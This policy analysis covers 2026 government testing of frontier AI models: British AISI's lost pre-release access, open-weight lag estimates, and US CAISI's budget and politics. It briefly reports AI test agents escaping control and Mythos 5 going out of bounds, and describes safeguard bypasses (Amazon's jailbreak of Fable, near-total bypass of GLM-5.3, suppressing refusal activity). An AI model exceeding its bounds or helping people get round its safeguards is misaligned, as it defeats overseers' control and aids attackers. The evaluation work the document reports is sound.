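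The security argument is also weaker for a model already on sale. Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 and came out the same day. Keeping the model from British officials after that would do little to protect American networks, unless the worry was that versions without safeguards, which are much more dangerous, might leak. That worry would have been reasonable, because AISI had lost control of some of its test agents in July, but it was not the reason the official gave.

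Accounts differ on how much choice the companies had. Politico and Reuters described a request, while Butcher wrote that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing. The difference may have mattered little in practice. The US government had temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, so Anthropic knew what could follow a refusal. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models.

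### What a missed test costs an estimator

Outside testers' results contribute to Anthropic's risk ratings and launch decisions, according to its system card for Mythos 5.1. Some outsiders tested the model, including METR, which looked at its ability to automate AI research, but Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. Anything AISI might have found would have come too late to affect the launch. AISI's pre-release tests of other models have identified dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and a developer that hears of a weakness before launch can fix it before criminals can use it.

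A missed model also leaves a gap in the series of results that forecasts depend on. Suppose the best models pass a test 10 percent of the time in June and 40 percent in November (these figures are invented). If the September model scored 25 percent, ability is rising fairly steadily. If it scored 10 percent, the whole increase came in about two months, and another could come just as fast. An analyst without the September result can't tell which is true and should give a wider forecast range for the following year. AISI can fill the gap by testing the old version later, if the developer still offers it.

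Never testing a model without its safeguards is harder to make up for. Anthropic let outside evaluators test Mythos 5.1 with its harmlessness training, without it, or in both versions. The public gets Fable 5.1, which blocks many requests in biology and cybersecurity. The difference between the two models could be large, since Anthropic judged that the earlier Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

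Safeguards can fail completely. A hostile state that stole a model's weights could run the model without the developer's filters and train it to stop refusing. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not prevent such a theft, Butcher reported. An estimator therefore needs to know what the model can do without safeguards, because the chance of a catastrophe after a theft depends on it, and nobody can measure that by testing the protected model.

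Washington was responsible for only part of the loss. AISI had paused its own highest-risk cyber testing until October, so it could not have run those tests on Mythos 5.1 before the launch, even with full access. The dispute probably did more to disrupt its work in biology, its tests of safeguards and its studies of how the model behaves.

### Testing after release

AISI could still learn a good deal about a model once it was on sale. Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities, so AISI could measure that skill without special permission. AISI could also try to get round the safeguards, which most criminals would face too. This test is about as informative after release as before.

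AISI could have tested Opus 5.5 to get a rough idea of what Mythos 5.1 could do. Opus 5.5 went on general sale three weeks after Mythos 5.1 and matched or beat it on every cyber evaluation that Anthropic reported. But Opus 5.5 has its own cyber safeguards, so the results would have been a lower limit. AISI would also have had to rely on Anthropic's comparison of the two models.

Much of the information in a risk estimate, such as the number of ransomware gangs or the cost of a successful attack, doesn't depend on early access. For an estimate of yearly harm from cybercrime, a 40-day delay is a minor problem. The delay matters far more if ministers want to know whether a model is safe to release, or if the harm could be sudden and irreversible.

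Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI has much to offer besides pre-release testing. They want it to support British companies that assess AI systems, for example by helping to set requirements for assessing AI in critical infrastructure. They also want it to do more research on how to identify and trace the actions of AI agents. Less pre-release work would free some staff for this. These are sensible uses of AISI's skills, but the government would not learn from them what an unreleased model can do.

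### Dependence on the developer and on Washington

AISI relies on the goodwill of the companies it tests and, for American models, of the US government. A single developer may withhold a model because it is in a hurry or distrusts the tester's security. AISI can respond by working faster or improving its precautions, and it can still test other companies' models in the meantime. A request from the White House can end access to several developers' models at once, and AISI can't regain that access by improving its testing. Restoring access in October took lobbying by a minister.

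Britain has few alternatives to American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and Google DeepMind, though based in London, belongs to an American company. The US government is also most likely to intervene over the models it considers most dangerous. If that happens repeatedly, AISI will have gaps in its results for the models that matter most to an estimate of catastrophic risk, despite having plenty for ordinary models.

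Dependence on goodwill could also make AISI reluctant to publish bad news. Some evidence against this is that on 2 December, less than eight weeks after the reported reversal, AISI published its sandbox results for Mythos 5.2, which must have been unwelcome at Anthropic. But outsiders can't know what AISI decided to leave out.

### Whether voluntary access goes deeper

A serious argument for keeping access voluntary is that testers may learn more that way. A law has to specify what a company must hand over, and the company's lawyers can interpret the law narrowly. Engineers who trust the testers may lend them versions of a model that no customer sees, explain an odd result over the phone, or point out a weakness the testers would not have thought to ask about. A company that has to deal with an inspector may be more careful about what it says.

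AISI's experience partly supports this. OpenAI and Anthropic have given it internal details of their safeguards, and cooperation continued during the dispute. In September, while AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was preparing to review AISI's records of the July incident for its own investigation, which it published alongside AISI's in October.

The British government put some of this cooperation in writing by signing memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. The agreement with OpenAI provides for a programme to share technical information with AISI. Google DeepMind's covers access to its proprietary models, data and ideas for joint safety research, including work on monitoring models' reasoning. These exchanges go beyond ordinary product testing. But such memoranda are statements of intent, so AISI has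 no remedy if a company withholds a model.

Voluntary access can therefore be deep, but it isn't dependable, and it is sometimes shallow. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example. An institute that wants to publish regular estimates needs a minimum level of access that it can count on. A legal right to test each major model for 20 business days could provide that minimum and still let companies offer more. Some companies might share less voluntarily in response, but the loss would have to be large to outweigh the benefit of being able to test every major model.

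Such a right might not have helped in September. Creating one would take legislation, and Anthropic would then have faced contradictory demands from London and from Washington, which had already restricted its exports that summer. The company might have obeyed Washington and paid a British fine, or delayed its British launch. The dispute is good evidence against relying on goodwill alone, but it doesn't show that a British law would be enough.

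### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Britain's dependence on Washington came up again on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public.

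Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the weaknesses from a US briefing, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use, and agreed that there was no immediate threat.

A mathematical weakness is much easier for a government to confirm than a company's rating of its own model. Once cryptographers have the details, they can check the argument without access to the model that found it, and GCHQ has plenty of expert cryptographers. The likelihood of serious harm is harder to judge, because officials would need to know how much computing power an attack takes, how quickly banks and other organisations can replace the affected algorithms, and how soon somebody else will find the same weaknesses. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third might soon do so too.

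The access AISI regained in October might not have given Britain any earlier warning. Pre-release testing usually begins when a model is nearly ready for customers, but a developer can make a discovery like this with an internal model long before then.

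## Testing open-weight models without the developer's help

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither the company nor the White House can keep AISI from testing it. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and in 2026 both AISI and the US center, then called CAISI, tested several of them. The results are good evidence of what anyone with rented servers can do, but weaker evidence of what frontier models can do, because the best open models trail the best closed ones by several months.

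### Two American assessments

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and published the results on 1 May. CAISI used nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

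DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. An official who relied on those figures would have thought the gap was a quarter as long as CAISI found. The choice of tests seems to explain most of the disagreement. V4 Pro did nearly as well as the American models on well-known science and mathematics questions, but much worse on some tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

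The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. These are some of the scores in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026):

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's code (ExploitBench) | 21% | 38% | 41% | 57% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39% | 48% | 71% | 66% |
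| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 42% | 61% | 78% | 80% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91% | 91% | 96% | 93% |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. It judged the model to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks without an obviously malicious purpose, it never refused. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models.

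### How to calculate the lag

The simplest way to measure how far an open model trails closed ones is to find the first closed model that did about as well and count the months between their releases. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, uses this method. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow hacking tasks and also ran the models on simulated networks. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

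CAISI first combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. CAISI assumes that each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and that the model's chance of success is σ(θ − δ). The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. CAISI then uses a computer to find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

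On CAISI's published scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would have odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93 percent chance of success.

The answer depends a good deal on the test:

| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
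|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI's narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's overall score | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's hacking score | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's overall score | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
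| GLM-5.2 | AISI's simulated corporate network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the simulated corporate network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even when it came out. On that test, then, DeepSeek lagged the frontier by more than seven months, which is outside AISI's headline range. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

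AISI found the same matches when it raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million per task and used a larger set of tasks, which suggests that the lower limit had not distorted the comparison. Both institutes also matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, which is reassuring.

The apparent narrowing since 2025 is less certain, because the 2026 figure comes from only two models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier on hacking. That would return the gap to the lower end of the 2025 range, though Epoch AI's index differs from AISI's tests.

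How far open models lag also depends on the date of the comparison. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that several leading open models were roughly two to six months behind at launch on an index of general ability. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open models are probably further behind the best models inside the companies.

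### What the weights add

Testers who have a model's weights can stop it from refusing requests, for example by suppressing the internal pattern that produces refusals. They can also train the model further, perhaps on examples of malicious code, to see what a well-funded attacker could make it do. To test a closed model without its safeguards, an institute has to ask the developer for a special version.

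Institutes can repeat a test as often as they can afford, which helps them detect attacks that rarely succeed. If a model completes an attack once in 500 attempts, ten attempts will almost certainly all fail. UK AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. A thousand runs would cost about $85,000 with Opus and $1,200 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Criminals can pay the same low prices, so the results are also relevant to how many attacks to expect.

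Testers who hold the weights can record a model's internal activity while it runs. They could look for activity that suggests the model is treating the task as a possible test, then strengthen or weaken that activity and see whether the model's behaviour changes. For Mythos 5.2, AISI would need Anthropic's help to do this. The developer of an open model also can't alter or withdraw a copy that an institute has saved, so testers can run harder tests on it years later.

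The two institutes used only some of these options in their published comparisons. CAISI ran the open models on its own rented servers but did not remove their trained-in refusals. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, AISI tried again. AISI did not tune the open models for better performance, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. Both sets of scores are best read as lower limits.

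Smaller institutes can do this work too. Japan's AI safety institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October and found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

An institute still has to wait for the weights. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July, but the way the model was hosted limited them to a few tests. The assessment bases the model's overall hacking score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and gives it a wider range of uncertainty than other models' scores. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August while it worked on safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese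 lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By the time an institute has the weights, everyone else has them too and nobody can recall them, so its findings can help people prepare but can't prevent the release.

### What the weights leave out

A model's weights don't include a record of its training. NVIDIA, which offers GLM-5.2 on its platform, lists the size, collection and labelling of the model's training data as undisclosed. Without that information, testers can't easily tell whether a model solved the problems in a public benchmark or had seen the answers during training. This is one reason CAISI keeps some tests private.

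Z.ai also published no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, so CAISI had nothing to check its own results against in those areas. If Z.ai saw worrying behaviour during training, outside testers would have to rediscover it.

The most important information an institute would lack for a risk estimate is who uses the model and for what. The developer of a closed model has usage logs that a government might one day obtain, but no complete log exists for an open model because people run copies on private machines that nobody monitors. An institute would have only police and incident reports to rely on.

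Open weights make it easier to estimate what share of criminals will get past a model's safeguards, because an institute can assume that almost any determined group will. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing model, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the test.

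### Can open models stand in for the frontier?

At the doubling times AISI has measured for hacking tasks, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models could handle tasks roughly two to five times as long as the best open ones. An institute with no access to closed models could multiply the task lengths it measures on open models by this factor to estimate a range for the best closed ones.

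This works only if progress is smooth and the two groups of models differ mainly in degree. In the joint test, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage of an exploit, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading American models reached it in 20 of 41 tasks on average, so an institute could not have estimated their result by multiplying Kimi K3's score of zero by any factor.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 may lag on hacking because of its training data. If Moonshot AI trained it partly on Claude's answers, as a White House adviser has alleged, those answers would have included little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block it. The lag on hacking could then be longer than the lag on general ability, and an institute could infer little from either about the lag on biology.

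An institute that tests only open-weight models can also miss sudden gains in closed frontier models. UK AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, has stronger security than its earlier corporate network and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it, whereas GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

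Open models are an even poorer guide to how a closed model is inclined to behave. In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 went out of bounds far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Since two closed frontier models differed that much on the same tests, there is little reason to expect an open model from a third company to predict how either one behaves.

The lag is more useful for forecasting when open models will match closed ones. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so a lag of four to seven months implied that anyone might be able to download a similar model between August and November. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models with comparable exploit-building skills had arrived. Barry's more cautious estimate of six to seven months would put open models in August level with closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

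For some estimates, an open model is the right one to test anyway, because a ransomware gang that would struggle to get past Anthropic's filters can use GLM-5.3 freely. An institute could also check, without asking permission, whether each new open model has reached the threshold in Halstead and Righetti's worm survey. But testing open models would give a government little warning of a danger that first appears in an unreleased American model or inside the company that built it.

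### Whether the American tests serve a competitive aim

Critics can reasonably suspect that the US center, CAISI, tests Chinese models partly to help American companies. NIST says the center's duties include assessing "adversary" systems and the state of international competition, and working to ensure American dominance of international standards. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes an earlier study that compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on cost and adoption as well as performance and security. Some supporters want the tests to justify restrictions. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official argues that published results would make limits on Chinese models more credible and more likely to survive a legal challenge.

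Measurements made with a competitive motive can still be accurate, and CAISI has done several things that make bias easier to detect. It ran the same benchmarks on American models and published its settings. It reproduced some of the Chinese developers' own scores to check that it had set up their models properly. It also reported results that favoured the Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and none of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2.

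The comparisons still depend on American developers in one respect. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that ordinary customers can't get, with the outer filters turned off. It turned the filters on for its safeguard tests of the American models it included. Both choices are defensible, because the first measures full ability and the second measures what the public receives. But the two sets of results come from different versions of the American models, and no single version is both as capable and as safe as the combined results suggest.

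Checks by people outside the US government are the best answer to the suspicion. AISI's hacking comparison matches CAISI's, and the nonprofit SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading American models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Several of CAISI's tests, including PortBench and the safeguard questions, are private, so outsiders can't repeat them. CAISI could let a foreign institute run them on both Chinese and American models.

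Selective publication is harder to detect. The former official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months while Commerce Department leaders hesitated. A commitment to publish every assessment by a fixed date, whichever country the model came from, would make it harder for officials to release only the convenient ones.

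## The US center's budget, staff and political control

The US center has skilled testers, but probably too few to estimate catastrophic risk for several dangers at once. Its yearly appropriation would pay for fewer than 30 technical staff. In 2026 it lost two directors, and it gave up much of its freedom to publish and some of its independence from the White House. Its test results seem to have had little effect on the government's biggest decisions about AI models that year.

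### Money

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal year 2026. The center also had a $10 million loan to spend over 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal technology projects. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that in May estimated the cost of the center's duties, counts half of the loan toward 2026, which brings the center's funding for that year to about $15 million.

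Comparisons with Britain differ because some include the loan and some don't. AISI's £66 million a year is about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counted the loan and put British funding at almost six times US funding. An Associated Press report published by ABC News counted only the $10 million and put the center's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. The $10 million figure is probably the better guide to the center's current funding, because the loan covered only the period to the end of September 2026.

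The table shows roughly what different budgets would pay for. The staff numbers in the first two rows are estimates based on IFP's full cost of $350,000 a year per technical employee.

| Yearly budget | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $10 million (appropriation alone) | At most 28 technical staff, with nothing left for computing |
| $15 million (2026, with half the loan) | At most 42 technical staff, with nothing left for computing |
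| $26 million (IFP's "limited" center) | Basic tests of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, and baseline standards |
| $27 million (the president's request for 2027) | Rapid tests of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models, and assessments of AI progress in the US and abroad |
| $84 million (IFP's "equipped" center) | More frequent and thorough tests, joint work with intelligence agencies, and analysis of attacks that used AI |

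IFP estimated the cost of the duties the administration had already given the center, which do not include estimating the likelihood of a catastrophe. A SaferAI-style study of cybercrime takes up to 81 months of expert work, which would cost up to $2.4 million at $350,000 per full-time year. That is nearly a quarter of the center's appropriation but less than 3 percent of AISI's budget. Long tests would also be hard to afford. If a set of week-long hacking tasks costs up to $600,000 per model, testing five models would cost up to $3 million.

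The data on attacks may be the most valuable part of the $84 million version for estimating risk. The administration's AI Action Plan proposes a center to which banks, utilities and other companies would report attacks that used AI. The limited version of the US center would barely take part, but the $84 million version would help set up the reporting center and analyse the reports, which would supply some of the missing evidence on how often such attacks happen.

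Even $84 million may be too low. IFP assumes that a test, once built, can run for many years before it needs major changes. But Cybench became too easy in less than a year, so some tests may need replacing at least once a year. IFP also calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government's budget. That figure is a poor target, because testing a model costs about the same in either country.

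The center may get more money. The $27 million request would nearly triple its appropriation, though officials prepared it before Mythos Preview appeared. One bill in Congress would give the center a legal basis and raise its funding to $20 million, and an early draft of another would authorise $100 million.

### Staff and expertise

The center does not appear to publish a headcount, but Transformer wrote in July that AISI had more than three times as many staff as the center. If this ratio holds for AISI's technical staff of about 100, the center has about 30 technical people, which roughly fits what $10 million could pay for. These people have to cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, Chinese models, technical standards and relations with developers, so losing one or two specialists could end a line of work. ABC News reported in November that staff had left the center but did not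 say how many.

Staff quality is less of a worry. Transformer reports that the center is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, previously led model alignment work at OpenAI.

The center can offer salaries similar to AISI's, so pay doesn't explain why it is so much smaller, but AISI can afford to hire many more people. IFP's cost model uses a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, which is almost the same as AISI's top rate of £145,000. IFP expects senior researchers to need more, and NIST has special authority to pay it.

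The center can also borrow expertise from other agencies. IFP expects it to develop tests on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers with the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Energy, which have relevant specialists. Their help would be especially useful for a risk estimate, but those specialists have other work, and the center can't order them to put it aside.

### Agreements with developers

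In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson said the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were still in force, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The department had renegotiated them to reflect the AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary's directions to the center. The agreements provide for tests before release, assessments afterwards and related research.

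This gave the center a way to test models from most of the leading American developers. But Transformer pointed out that nobody at those companies or in the federal government has to act on the center's findings. Later in May, the department removed the section of its website that described the three new agreements and did not explain why. The agreements may well have continued, but the public could see less of what the companies had promised.

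The effects of this testing are also harder to see than in Britain. Transformer reported that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the center. The center may have reported its findings privately, or it may have concentrated on what models can do and left testing their safeguards to others.

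### The removal of Collin Burns

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the center. The White House removed him four days later, after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk. The Commerce Department gave a milder account, reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. The department said it had picked Chris Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process, and an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve.

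The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had named the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

Officials had reason to be cautious, because a director who had recently worked for a developer might favour it. They could have dealt with that risk by keeping Burns out of decisions about Anthropic. Removing him may have discouraged other researchers at the company from applying for government jobs. The center's test results had no obvious bearing on the choice of director.

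### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It provides for a classified process to measure how good AI models are at hacking and a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine the most capable models early.

The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, had 60 days to set this up. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The order rules out any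 licensing requirement, so developers can decline to take part.

Thirty days is about 21 working days, roughly the EU code's standard. The NSA also has expert hackers and intelligence about foreign attackers, which the center lacks.

But the classified process covers only hacking, so the government would still need other tests for biological weapons and for models that act against their operators' wishes. The process also leads to a capability threshold, not a risk estimate, and outsiders can't examine the judgement of danger behind the threshold.

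The center does not appear in the order. The three lead agencies consult the commerce secretary through NIST's director, but NIST is not on the list of bodies that the NSA consults about which models to cover. According to Gizmodo, the Wall Street Journal reported that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing.

The Journal described the order as a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Bessent had raised concerns about how Mythos could affect the financial sector, and that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had been receptive. The center may have supplied some of the technical background, but the reporting doesn't indicate that its tests determined what the order contained.

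The order told agencies to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Its records could still help with risk estimates by showing how many serious flaws the new models uncover and how long organisations take to fix them, both of which affect how often attacks succeed.

### The pause in publication

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models. The stated reason was that the government was still implementing the executive order. Officials were also increasingly worried that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Gizmodo reported that the center was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

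Despite the pause, the center published assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. These included scores for American models only for comparison. Either the pause applied mainly to reviews of American models, or officials made exceptions for Chinese ones. In November ABC News reported that the center had stopped publishing its research.

If the center published only its assessments of Chinese models, it would leave out the American models in which a new danger is likely to appear first. It would also strengthen the suspicion that the center tests Chinese models to help American companies.

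In a letter of 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026), Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, to let the center publish again. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the center's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported the NSA's role in security and asked only that publication resume "to the extent possible". ABC News reported that Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

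### Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, three days after the report of the pause, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only days before. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, received no detailed explanation in advance, and suspended both models for all users, according to *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (The Irish Times, reprinted from the Financial Times).

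The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a possible way round Fable's safeguards that got the model to reveal security flaws in software. Amazon told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with US officials on the day of the order. He reportedly raised concerns about frontier models in general, not just Anthropic's.

People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved it for launch days before its release. The center seems to have been one of those agencies. Transformer wrote that Fall had reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities and that his office appeared to have tested it shortly before the suspension.

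The center may have missed the weakness that Amazon found, or it may have found similar ones and considered them acceptable. The second explanation is plausible because such weaknesses are common. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Financial Times that developers cannot fully fix them and that OpenAI's and Google's models probably had similar capabilities. Security experts said fixing the weakness would take weeks and might not prevent new problems. The center has not published its assessment, so outsiders cannot compare it with Amazon's report.

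A risk estimate would have been more useful to officials here than another test, because they needed to know how much more damage criminals would do with Fable available than without it. Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers could use any of three equally capable models and would cause $900 million of extra damage a year. Removing one model would prevent much less than $300 million of that damage, because most attackers would switch to another. It would also stop people from using that model to find and fix flaws.

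The restrictions did not apply to OpenAI's leading models, although those models had shown comparable capabilities. Officials said the decision was about national security and not the administration's disputes with Anthropic, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth linked the decision to his own criticism of the company.

Transformer concluded that the center's evaluations had little influence. It attributed the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including Wiles, Bessent, several business leaders and David Sacks, the former AI czar. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, so the center may have helped work out how to end the suspension. But Bessent and Wiles were the ones who pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access.

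The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, and Transformer says the center again played a peripheral part in the decision. Much less is known about this case, including what information officials were waiting for. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called such case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy". These interventions probably made developers feel less free to decline the voluntary 30-day preview, since they had seen what the government could do to a model it disliked.

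### An acting director

Fall resigned in July, three months after he took over. The Commerce Department said his appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, added the center to his duties. The department expected to announce a new center director within weeks, but the post was still vacant on 8 November.

Raman can keep the testing going, but he also has to run the rest of NIST. A part-time head is in a weak position to defend an unwelcome estimate against senior officials. By contrast, AISI's director and chief strategy officer were able to sign a warning to the prime minister.

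### The unpublished testing framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the voluntary framework was finished by its deadline but would not say what it contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with invited companies.

People briefed on those meetings described the contents to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open-weight models. During the 30-day review, companies and officials would have to keep each model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log their access.

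Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the released version. This makes the results more relevant to what customers will get but leaves less time to fix problems. The government may also learn little about early versions that developers already use internally, where Anthropic sees much of the danger from misalignment.

Various officials would carry out the review, with no single agency in charge. This could bring in more expertise, but it leaves unclear who would make the final judgement about risk. Transformer reported in July that the center would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards, and Reuters still described it in October as having a part in the framework.

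The White House decided not to publish the document. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details and that it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. Semafor reported that companies that had not been briefed might stay out because they knew too little about the process.

Critics with different views of regulation objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work" (Fortune, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about overregulation, told Semafor that the administration was creating a de facto licensing regime.

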